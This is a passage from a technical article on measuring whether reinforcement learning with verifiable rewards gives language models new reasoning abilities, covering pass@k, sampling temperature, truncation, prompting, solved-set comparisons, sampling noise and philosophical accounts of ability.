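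| Temperature | Chance of the unlikely token, each time (%) | Chance of no slip in 500 tokens (%) | pass@1,024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 99.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 60.6 | 46.3 |
| 1.5 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

Real problems behave similarly. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four models on mathematics, programming and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. On some questions, the model was always right at temperature 0 and got worse as temperature rose. On the rest, its most likely answer was wrong, and the success rate rose from zero to a peak before falling.

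The best temperature also depends on k. In these tests, the best mixture of temperatures outperformed any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but choosing one temperature for each k recovered much of that gain. A curve drawn at a single temperature can therefore be too low for some values of k. The size of the effect varies by benchmark. In *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a paper on continued pretraining, pass@1 on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 37.2% near temperature 0 to 22.8% at temperature 1, while pass@128 hardly changed. On AIME 2025, pass@128 was highest at temperature 0.5 and much lower at both ends of the temperature range.

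Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, pooled samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.2. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the problems with 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6 and 73.3% with the pooled samples. The pooled set was about twelve times as large, so they also drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature. The extra samples produced new correct answers, but GPT-5 graded the reasoning behind them as invalid. The pooled samples still solved two more of the 30 problems than the larger single-temperature set.

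Researchers have concluded that some hard problems are solvable only at certain temperatures, but the counts for individual problems are too small to show this. On one problem, the model they tested succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if its success probability were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would fail all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

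### Matching the randomness of two models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues sampled the base and RL-trained models at temperature 0.6 and allowed up to 16,384 tokens in most tests. They chose 0.6 because the base model became less coherent and performed worse above 1.0, while the RL-trained model was fairly stable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports similar stability for an RL-trained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8, so the highest and lowest scores differed by about four problems.

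At the same temperature, an RL-trained model is usually less random than its base model, because RLVR concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Token entropy measures this randomness by applying the formula for answer-level entropy to next-token probabilities. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, they raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. Lower randomness therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

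Models with equal token entropy don't necessarily give equally varied answers. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to repeat whichever answer it had given most often before training, right or wrong. After 100 steps, its pass@1 had risen by 16.9 points, but its pass@32 had fallen by 4.9. Token entropy had fallen only from 0.344 to 0.329, because the few tokens that decide the answer have little weight in an average over thousands of routine ones. Matching the original model's entropy would therefore have required only a small change in temperature, although the trained model's answers had become much less varied.

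### Tokens that truncation removes

Yue and colleagues also used top-p sampling with a value of 0.95. At each step, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and sets all other probabilities to zero.

Common software applies the temperature before the cutoff, which makes the cutoff stricter at low temperatures. In the example above, the likely token has a probability of 97.5% at temperature 0.6. This exceeds the 95% cutoff by itself, so the unlikely token can never appear and pass@k is zero at every k. When there are only two possible tokens, these settings exclude any token whose probability at temperature 1 is below about 15%.

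The same cutoff can remove a solution from one model but not the other. Suppose the base model gives a necessary token a 20% chance at temperature 1, and RLVR reduces this to 10%. At temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, the base model picks the token 9% of the time and the RL-trained model never picks it. The RL-trained model would appear to have lost the solution, though it could still find the solution easily without truncation.

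Raising the temperature to 0.9 would restore the token and give it a probability of 8%, so the entropy-matching test also accounts for some losses of this kind. Because the base model leads in that test, truncation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repeating the comparison with top-p set to 1, which removes no tokens, would check this directly.

### Prompts and answer formats

A verifier can reject a correct answer because it fails to find the answer in the output. On GSM8K, Lin and colleagues scored Qwen3-0.6B at 13.9% when the answer had to follow a particular marker and 50.5% under a more lenient rule. In another test, the model had to solve MATH problems within 32 tokens. It put only 24% of its answers in the required box and scored 3.6%. When the researchers began each answer with the opening of the box, the score rose to 8.1% without any training. RL raised the score from 3.6% to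 13.9%, so formatting alone could account for more than two fifths of RL's gain.

Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts because they might have taught the base model something. With these prompts, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. On problems a model often solves, such output lowers pass@1 far more than pass@k at large k. If formatting errors reduce the model's success probability from 20% to 5%, pass@128 is still 99.9%. On problems it rarely solves, the loss is large even with many attempts. A fall in success probability from 0.2% to 0.05% cuts pass@1,024 from 87% to 40%.

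The plain prompts therefore probably exaggerated the RL-trained models' lead at k = 1 and understated the base models' coverage. Better prompts would more likely strengthen the crossover that Yue and colleagues found than remove it.

### The same weights with and without thinking mode

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before the solution. A prompt can turn this mode off by inserting an empty thinking section. Lin and colleagues used such a prompt when they trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on MATH, then tested the original and trained weights in both modes. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so it isn't strictly a base model.

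They drew 256 samples for each of 250 difficult MATH problems. When answering without thinking, the starting model failed all of its first 64 attempts on 50 of the problems. For these 50, they calculated CoT-Pass@192 from the other 192 samples, using Qwen3.8-27B to judge each solution three times. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Weights and mode | pass@1, all 250 | pass@256, all 250 | CoT-Pass@192, majority rule | CoT-Pass@192, unanimous rule |
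|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, no thinking | 25.8 | 89.6 | 16 | 10 |
| Before RL, thinking | 61.4 | 92.8 | 50 | 50 |
| After RL, no thinking | 62.9 | 92.8 | 52 | 52 |
| After RL, thinking | 68.6 | 93.2 | 60 | 60 |

Thinking mode raised the starting model's CoT-Pass@192 from 16% to 50% under the majority rule, the study's main rule, and from 10% to 50% under the unanimous rule. RL appears to add 36 points without thinking mode, but the gain is 10 points when both models use it (95% confidence interval 0 to 20).

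The effect is largest on these 50 problems partly because the researchers selected problems that the model had failed when it answered without thinking. Across all 250 problems, thinking added only 3.2 points to the starting model's pass@256. The experiment also covers only one small model and one training run.

A judge biased against short solutions could have produced the same pattern. To check, Lin and colleagues had the judge assess 150 solutions to easier problems for each of three conditions, all with correct answers. It approved 81.3% of those from the starting model without thinking, 91.3% from the RL-trained model without thinking and 96.0% from the starting model with thinking. Even if every rejected solution were sound, a 19% rejection rate would reduce a score of 50% only to about 41%, not 16%. The judge could be stricter on hard problems, but people who read seven of its rejections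 agreed with all of them.

The two modes also had different length limits, 8,192 tokens without thinking and 16,384 with it. An output that reaches the limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. If only thinking-mode successes of at most 8,192 tokens are counted, the starting model's 50% falls to 46%, so the longer limit explains little of the difference.

The token limit affects pass@1 more than pass@256. The starting model's thinking-mode outputs were longer than the RL-trained model's, and 9.6% of them hit the 16,384-token limit, compared with 1.6% after RL. With the stricter limit, RL's advantage grows from 7.2 to 11.0 points at pass@1 but stays at 0.4 points at pass@256, so part of a gain in accuracy can come from finishing within the limit.

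These results suggest another possible explanation for the AIME gap that Wen and colleagues found with CoT-Pass@k. The gap might narrow if a prompt got their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to reason at greater length. But Qwen3-0.6B had learned its thinking mode in earlier training, and Qwen2.5-32B has no such mode to switch on.

### Tools and rounds of interaction

Tools give a model information that may not be in its weights. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues define PASS@(k, T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction (T is not the temperature here). They drew a separate set of samples for each T.

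Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions and given a search tool covering ten paragraphs per question. Comparison questions need two independent searches, while bridge questions need a second search that depends on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts at temperature 0.7.

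| Search rounds (T) | Comparison, before RL | Comparison, after RL | Bridge, before RL | Bridge, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 84 | 85 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 82 | 85 | 76 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| 5 | 82 | 86 | 77 | 81 |

Access to search had a much larger effect than training. With five rounds, RL added four questions in each category. On 100 MATH problems without tools, both models solved 84. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on tasks that require several dependent steps.

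The evidence for this is limited. The RL-trained model solved five bridge questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The paper defines expansion as solving a question that the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts, but 64 failed attempts can't establish that a question meets this definition. The comparison with supervised training is stronger. A model trained on worked solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 bridge questions, and the RL-trained model solved all but one of those and nine others.

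More rounds don't always help. The paper proves that PASS@(k, T) can't fall as T rises, but the proof assumes that a model behaves the same way when it is allowed more rounds. In the experiment, the starting model's pass@1 on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, possibly because it kept searching when it should have answered.

### Identical settings or the best for each model

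Comparing two models at identical settings shows the effect of replacing one with the other and changing nothing else. It also prevents researchers from tuning the settings more carefully for one model. But the shared settings may suit one model better, as the prompt without thinking did in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

Giving each model its best settings is more informative for a claim about latent capability, because a failure under unsuitable settings is weak evidence that the weights lack a skill. In the agent study, the starting model did best on comparison questions with one search round, and the RL-trained model did best with five. Comparing their best scores reduces the gap from four questions to two. On bridge questions, both models did best with five rounds, and the gap remains four.

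A fair comparison of two models' coverage should use the same range of sampling settings for both. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, an RL-trained version of it, on AIME 2025. When they only drew more samples, Qwen3-4B still solved fewer problems than Polaris-4B. When they pooled its samples across temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it solved as many, with each model missing three problems. However, they sampled Polaris-4B only at its recommended temperature of 1.4, and pooling might have raised its coverage too.

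Picking the best setting after seeing the results can also inflate the score through luck. With 30 problems and a worst-case standard error of 9 points, the best of 12 equally good temperatures would beat their average by about 15 points by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing settings on separate problems. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature depends more on k than on question difficulty, so the separate problems don't have to match the benchmark's difficulty closely.

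Temperature and truncation change only how the software draws from the model's distribution. Worked examples, search results and error messages from a proof checker add information, so a success that depends on them is weaker evidence that the skill was already in the weights. The three example proofs that helped the base model of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 may have shown it only the expected format, or they may have supplied proof techniques. Testing the model with examples that show the format but contain no useful techniques would help to determine which.

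## Which problems are solved, not only how many

A pass@k curve is an average over problems, so it can't show which ones a model solved. Two models can have the same coverage but solve different problems, and a single hard problem can make their curves cross. The claim that RLVR adds no new abilities is about individual problems, so researchers have also compared each model's solved set, which is the set of problems it solved at least once in a fixed number of samples.

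### How single-problem curves combine

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks a benchmark's pass@k curve into one curve per problem. If a single sample has a small probability p of solving a problem, that problem's curve reaches about 63% near k = 1/p. The table combines the curves of an easy problem with p = 0.5 and a hard one with p = 0.002. Figures in the table are percentages.

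| k | Easy problem | Hard problem | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 0.8 | 47.3 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 51.6 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 22.6 | 61.3 |
| 1,024 | 100.0 | 87.1 | 93.6 |

Beyond k = 16, almost all of the rise comes from the hard problem. A model with the probabilities swapped between the two problems would have the same average pass@k at every k. If the smaller probability were zero in both models, their curves would still be identical, but the models would solve no problem in common.

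A single problem can make two models' pass@k curves cross. Suppose that on 29 of 30 problems, a base model has a 0.2 probability of success per attempt and the RL-trained model has 0.8. On the last problem, the base model's probability is 0.01 and the RL-trained model never succeeds. The base model's expected pass@k overtakes the RL-trained model's at k = 23, even though the RL-trained model is four times as likely to solve each of the other 29 problems in a single attempt.

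### The solved sets on AIME24 and LiveCodeBench

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues list the AIME24 problems that Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained version each solved. For Code-R1 and its starting model, they list the problems each solved in one block of LiveCodeBench.

| Problems | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench block |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by both models | 19 | 19 |
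| Solved only before RLVR | 4 | 4 |
| Solved only after RLVR | 0 | 1 |
| Solved by neither | 7 | 27 |

The base model solved 23 AIME24 problems, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved. The totals alone could not have shown this overlap, because the RL-trained model would also have solved 19 if it had lost ten of the base model's problems and gained six new ones.

In the coding block, Code-R1 solved problem 430, which the starting model never solved. Yue and colleagues describe the trained model's solved set as nearly a subset of the starting model's, but in their summary they drop the "nearly" and treat every problem solved after RLVR as solvable before it. Problem 430 is an exception unless the starting model would solve it with more samples.

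These lists are short enough that uneven splits can arise by chance. Suppose each problem that only one model solved was equally likely to be solved by either one. With four such problems, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. With five, a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0, in favor of either model, would occur more than a third of the time.

### Preserved, gained and lost problems

Wu and colleagues made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They sort problems into four classes: preserved (both models solve it), gained (only the trained model does), lost (only the starting model does) and unsolved by both. With P, G and L for the numbers of preserved, gained and lost problems, they define three rates:

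- **Retention**, P / (P + L), is the share of the starting model's solved problems that the trained model also solves.
- **Discovery**, G / (P + G), is the share of the trained model's solved problems that are new.
- **Net change**, (G − L) / (P + G + L), is positive if the trained model solves more problems overall.

On the AIME24 lists, retention is 83%, discovery is 0% and net change is −17%. The next table gives six of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, with rates in percent.

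| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Unsolved by both | Retention | Discovery | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93.2 | 2.0 | −4.9 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 96.9 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
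| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 88.0 | 9.8 | −2.2 |

The models generated 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per problem in other subjects. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, which generated 256 per problem and was tested only on mathematics. None of the starting models here was a plain base model, and most had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought.

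Losses exceed gains in every row, but the starting models already solved most of the problems, so more problems could be lost than gained. Training lost 12% of the 865 problems that OLMo-2-1B's starting model solved and gained 12% of the 682 it failed. AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost 2% of the problems its starting model solved and gained 4% of those it failed. Coverage still fell, but a low discovery rate doesn't by itself show that training rarely helps a model solve problems it previously failed.

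Training can also change which problems a model solves without changing how many. On a set of 50 language questions, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its starting model each solved 12, but they had only 10 in common.

Whether a model gains more problems than it loses depends on the kind of training. Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways and drew 256 samples per problem. On 675 olympiad problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25, while the RLVR algorithm DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

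### Studies with more gains

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) compares which problems were solved on MATH500, AMC23 and three years of AIME, with 256 samples per problem. It trains two small models with ordinary GRPO and with its own variant, Flat-GRPO, which favors weights whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. It reports the percentages of problems lost and gained on each benchmark and averages the five benchmarks with equal weight. The last two columns below convert these percentages back into numbers of problems, out of 630.

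| Starting model and training | Lost, average (%) | Gained, average (%) | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 6.3 | 5.4 | 13 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Flat-GRPO | 2.8 | 6.3 | 9 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 6.9 | 10.4 | 20 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Flat-GRPO | 6.0 | 11.3 | 28 | 55 |

In the first row, GRPO gained more problems than it lost, although Kim and colleagues read the row as a net loss of coverage. The average is negative because one AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH500 problems. This weighting also explains why Flat-GRPO has a much lower loss rate than GRPO on the Qwen model, where it lost only four fewer problems. On the Llama model, it lost more problems than GRPO did.

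Whether the average rises or falls also depends on the training run. The Qwen model's average pass@256 was 64.0% before training and 63.1% after the GRPO run in the table, but the mean over three GRPO runs was 64.8%.

Some gains may not come from better reasoning. Most were on MATH500, where outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens and the untrained Qwen model solved only 72% of problems in 256 attempts. The larger Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% in tests by Yue and colleagues. The token limit or a strict answer checker may have kept correct solutions from being counted until training made them shorter or better formatted.

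Gains far outnumber losses in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications that a computer can run. Given up to 256 samples on each of 300 problems, the model solved 33 only after RL and one only before it. The gap between the starting model and the trained one was still shrinking, from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256. A problem the starting model failed 256 times could still have a success probability of up to 1.2%, so more samples would probably move some of the 33 into the preserved class, solved both before and after RL.

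### Two runs of the same model

A model sampled twice will often have two different solved sets. Let q = (1 − p)^n be the chance that all n samples of a problem fail. The chance that the first run solves the problem and the second doesn't is

(1 − q)q.

The reverse outcome is equally likely. Each outcome has a probability of at most 25%, reached when q = 1/2, which means p is about 0.69/n. Such a problem appears as lost or gained in half of all comparisons even though the model has not changed. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a problem appears as lost.

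| Success probability (p) | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 24.6 |
| 0.001 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.003 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Drawing more samples shifts this turnover to problems that the model solves more rarely. A hard benchmark may have many such problems, so the turnover won't necessarily shrink.

Several studies have measured how results differ between runs of the same model. Kim and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times without further training, and the spread they report for pass@256 on AIME24 fits totals of 13, 15 and 15 solved problems. Results can change more when the model gets only one attempt per task. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model ran twice at temperature 0. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent configurations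 twice on 50 tasks. One configuration solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, failing three it had solved before and solving five it had failed.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that solved sets vary between draws, but they didn't compare two runs of the same model. Their counts still allow a partial test, because gains and losses are equally likely between two such runs. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 175 losses and 48 gains are more than eight standard errors from an even split, so its lower coverage isn't sampling noise. The net losses of AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B are also too large to be plausible as chance. OLMo-2-1B's split of 104 to 83 could plausibly be chance, since random variation would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. For Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B, the figure is about one in three. In the GRPO results from Kim and colleagues, the Llama model's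 net gain is too large to be plausible as chance, but the Qwen model's isn't.

On average, noise cancels out of the net change in problems solved, but it inflates the counts of both gained and lost problems. All 48 of ProRL-1.5B-v2's gains could be noise, in which case about 48 of its losses would be too. This matters for the RLVR debate, which is about whether any of the gains are real.

### Testing whether a problem really changed class

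The most direct check is to run the starting model twice with the same number of samples and count the problems that only one run solves. If the trained model solves clearly more of the problems the first run missed than the second run does, sampling chance doesn't explain all of its gains.

Researchers who have kept the success counts can estimate this baseline without new samples by splitting one model's samples into two random halves. If a problem has c successes, the chance that they all fall in the first half is about 1/2^c. Summing this over all problems with at least one success gives the expected number solved only in the first half. A benchmark with six problems solved once, four solved twice and two solved three times would have about 4.3 apparent losses and as many apparent gains from these problems alone. With n samples per problem, each half contains n/2, so the two models have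 to be compared at n/2 samples. For AIME24, Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved but not how often, so readers can't calculate the baseline from their lists.

Resampling only the problems that changed class takes fewer samples than repeating the whole run. Drawing 1,024 new samples from each model on each of the four lost AIME24 problems would take 8,192 in total, compared with 61,440 for the original comparison. If p is 0.001 for both models on one of these problems, each has a 64% chance of solving it in the new run, whatever happened in the first. If RLVR had instead reduced p from 0.01 to 0.0001, the base model would succeed about ten times and the RL-trained model probably not at all. The analysis should use only the new samples, because the problems were selected for a difference in the old ones. Resampling only these problems misses real losses that were counted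 as preserved because the RL-trained model solved them by luck.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a version of this check with eight samples per problem. It treats the number of problems that only the base model solves as a measure of noise, then resamples and reads the problems that only one model solves. This control can overestimate noise and so understate gains, because the base-only problems include any real losses.

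Another safeguard is to require a large change in the success rate. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in made-up algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems with no successes in 128 samples before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and these problems averaged about 60%. Noise can't explain this, because even if a problem's true success rate before training had been 2.3%, the upper bound after 128 failures, a second run of 128 samples would reach 16 successes less than once in a million times.

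Wang, Li and colleagues explain the jump by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it solves the problem in about 17%. They call the result a new capability. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the problem could count as gained at n = 128 and preserved at n = 1,024.

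Repeated measurements during training can also separate noise from a trend. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, with 256 samples per problem. The number of AIME24 problems it solved moved between 25 and 24 for the first 180 steps, as it might if one problem were near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 samples. The number then fell to 22 by step 240 and stayed there. On the olympiad problems, losses relative to the starting model rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while gains fell from 13 to 5.

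*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also finds that some problems newly solved at epoch 2 of training were unsolved again at epoch 20. It interprets this as the model gaining and then losing the ability to solve them. But a problem with a constant low success probability could show the same pattern by chance, so these problems in particular need resampling.

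None of these checks shows whether a change would recur if the training were repeated. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared independent RL runs and found that they tended to improve the same problems. Some problems consistently gained more than others across runs, and these shared differences accounted for 87% of the variance in a single run's gains for one base model and 45% for another.

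### Guesses and faulty solutions in the solved sets

Lucky guesses and false positives can change a problem's class. For example, if training makes a model's guesses less varied, problems it used to solve by luck will appear as lost.

Some of the losses that Wu and colleagues report fit this explanation. In puzzles about family relationships, the answer is a single word such as "aunt", and guessing among 20 such words would solve almost every puzzle within 128 attempts. The starting model's coverage rose from 14% with one attempt to 100% with 1,024, while ProRL's rose only from 84% to 88%. ProRL could have lost coverage here only because it kept repeating the same wrong words. An earlier version, ProRL-1.5B-v1, lost 163 problems in the main comparison, and 26 of these were short factual questions from SimpleQA, which test recall more than reasoning.

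False positives can affect every class. The Aimeville problem from AIME24 counts as preserved, although the base model's printed solution reached the answer, 73, through two errors that cancelled out. When only solutions approved by a judge count, as in CoT-Pass@k, RLVR gained 22 AIME problems and lost none for the one pair of models that Wen and colleagues compared. The judge can also make errors.

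Listing the problems each model solved makes these errors easier to check, because it shows which problems a disputed conclusion depends on. For the AIME24 comparison by Yue and colleagues, a reader would need to examine the base model's correct samples for only four problems, numbers 4, 11, 17 and 19 in their list.

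## How often a model must succeed to count as able

Even if mathematicians read the base model's correct samples for those four problems and found them all sound, the model may have solved each problem only once or twice in 1,024 attempts. The last of the five premises is that a model has the ability to solve a problem if it ever produces a sound solution, however rarely.

### Why there has to be a minimum

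If any success probability above zero counts as ability, a model can solve every problem that has a correct solution within its length limit. The softmax function, which turns a model's scores into token probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Every text within the limit therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the sampling settings remove unlikely tokens. This means the probability p that a sample is correct is above zero. The chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks towards zero as k grows, so pass@k approaches 100%.

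The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. By this standard, no training could ever add an ability, including pretraining and the distillation that Yue and colleagues contrast with RLVR. Their conclusion that RLVR adds no new abilities would be true, but it would be equally true of any other training method.

The order of two models' curves is also no longer meaningful when k is extremely large. Almost all the remaining failures then come from each model's hardest problem, so the model more likely to solve its own hardest problem in one attempt is ahead. The order could depend on whether that probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion, a difference no realistic experiment could measure.

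Yue and colleagues reply that their base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts rather than an astronomical number. This is reasonable, but it changes the standard for counting a model as able from any success probability above zero to a success probability above some minimum.

Wu and colleagues define such a minimum precisely. For a small positive number ε, a model's accessible set contains the problems that it solves with probability greater than ε under stated sampling settings:

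A(ε) = {problems with p > ε}.

Here p is the combined probability of all correct outputs. Each output is far too improbable on its own to meet any useful minimum. If a model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.8, it will write that exact solution about once in 10^97 attempts. It can still solve the problem often, because it can write a correct solution in a vast number of ways.

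With a positive ε, training can add problems to the accessible set, but which ones depends on ε. If RLVR raises the model's success rate p on a problem from 0.002 to 0.6, the problem is new to the set when ε is 0.01, but not when ε is 0.001. Two researchers who chose different values of ε could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model had gained an ability.

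Wu and colleagues tie the threshold ε to the number of samples, n, because a model will rarely solve a problem in n samples if its chance of success on each one, p, is far below 1/n. Pass@k behaves like a gradual version of this threshold, rising from about 10% when p is 0.1/k to 95% when p is 3/k.

However, the number of samples depends on the researchers' budget. If they buy ten times as much computing time, ε falls to a tenth of its value and the model appears to gain abilities with the same weights. One could instead set ε to the lowest success rate at which RLVR would find a success to reinforce, but that depends on the training budget. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well a model can do after training. Basing ε on the model itself requires some view of what an ability is.

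### Rare success in the philosophy of ability

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rare success shows ability. Their arguments are easiest to compare when applied to the same case, such as a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and reasons soundly whenever it succeeds.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued against the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it. His counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses, is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once but cannot do it again. Kenny also said he could not spell "seize". He never knew whether the "e" or the "i" came first, so he guessed and was right half the time. This example shows that even a 50% success rate isn't enough to count as ability when a guess would do as well.

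Many philosophers conclude that ability requires control. The encyclopedia describes a related distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but has no intentional ability to roll sixes. Pass@k at large k counts successes of both kinds.

The model differs from the darts player because its solutions are sound. Each step supports the next, whereas nothing about the player's throw explains why this dart hit the bull. But sound solutions can also be rare accidents. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. The model will solve the problem only about once in 1,000 attempts, so every success will be both rare and sound. It still has much of the skill the problem requires, unlike the darts player, who has almost none. Rare sound solutions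 are good evidence that a model can often do the individual steps, but much weaker evidence that it can put them together.

In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) defends the principle that Kenny rejects, at least for people who try to do something and succeed. In his main example, Susie, a young child, hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws, the same success rate as the model. The natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because she certainly has no control over where the dart lands.

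If there is only a 50% chance that Susie will throw at all, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. So people who answer 0.1% when asked whether she can hit it aren't simply predicting whether she will. Mandelkern concludes that if she hits the bullseye on a particular throw, she was able to hit it on that throw.

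However, Mandelkern limits the principle to specific abilities, which concern one action at one time and place. He accepts that a single success doesn't show a general ability. Claims about latent capability are general, since they concern what a model can do across attempts. So even if he is right, a correct sample shows only that the model was able to solve the problem on that attempt.

Someone can have a general ability without being able to use it at a given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket, but still has the general ability to serve. This is probably the best analogy for a latent capability. A base model with an unsuitable prompt may be in the same position, and a better prompt would reveal what it can do. But if the model still fails 999 times in 1,000 under the best settings anyone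 can find, unsuitable settings don't explain the failures.

On the "success view" in Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020), a person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Jaster treats a person's track record as only evidence of that proportion. Leaving aside whether language models have intentions, the proportion corresponds to p under stated settings, and the track record to c/n.

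Jaster doesn't give a fixed number for "sufficiently high" because it depends on the context. One success in 1,000 attempts would be too low in most contexts. But a model with that success rate would solve the problem within 5,000 attempts 99.3% of the time, so on the success view it clearly has the ability to do that. Pass@k directly measures the ability to succeed within k attempts, but it is disputed whether this counts as the ability to solve the problem.

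### What the failures look like

An older idea holds that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried, and philosophers have also adapted it to machine-learning models. On one such account, a model has a capability if, with some prompt and sampling settings, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Other outputs don't count against the model. An output counts as an attempt if the answer changes when the relevant details of the problem change and stays the same when only the wording changes.

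When a model succeeds in only one of 1,000 outputs, whether it has the capability depends on the other 999. If it starts a suitable solution in those and makes a mistake, it almost always fails when it tries, so it lacks the capability under those settings. But a base model may instead continue the prompt with more exam questions or drift into unrelated text. Those outputs are not attempts, so the low success rate is weak evidence about its skill.

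Suppose researchers draw 10,000 samples, and the model attempts the problem in only ten of them but succeeds each time. They can then be 95% confident that the model succeeds in at least 74% of its attempts. That would be strong evidence of a latent capability, and it would suggest that prompting the model to attempt the problem every time could raise its success rate per sample from 0.001 to 0.74 or more.

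Researchers have to fix the test in advance. If they decide that an output was a real attempt only after seeing that it was correct, the model will seem to succeed every time it tries. They can also check how the answers change when they alter the problem, but if p stays at 0.001, they need about 10,000 samples of each altered problem to get ten correct solutions. Reading a random selection of failures takes much less work and would show whether a base model usually attempts the problem. Yue and colleagues read correct solutions to rarely solved problems, but for this question the incorrect outputs are at least as informative.

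### Cover@τ

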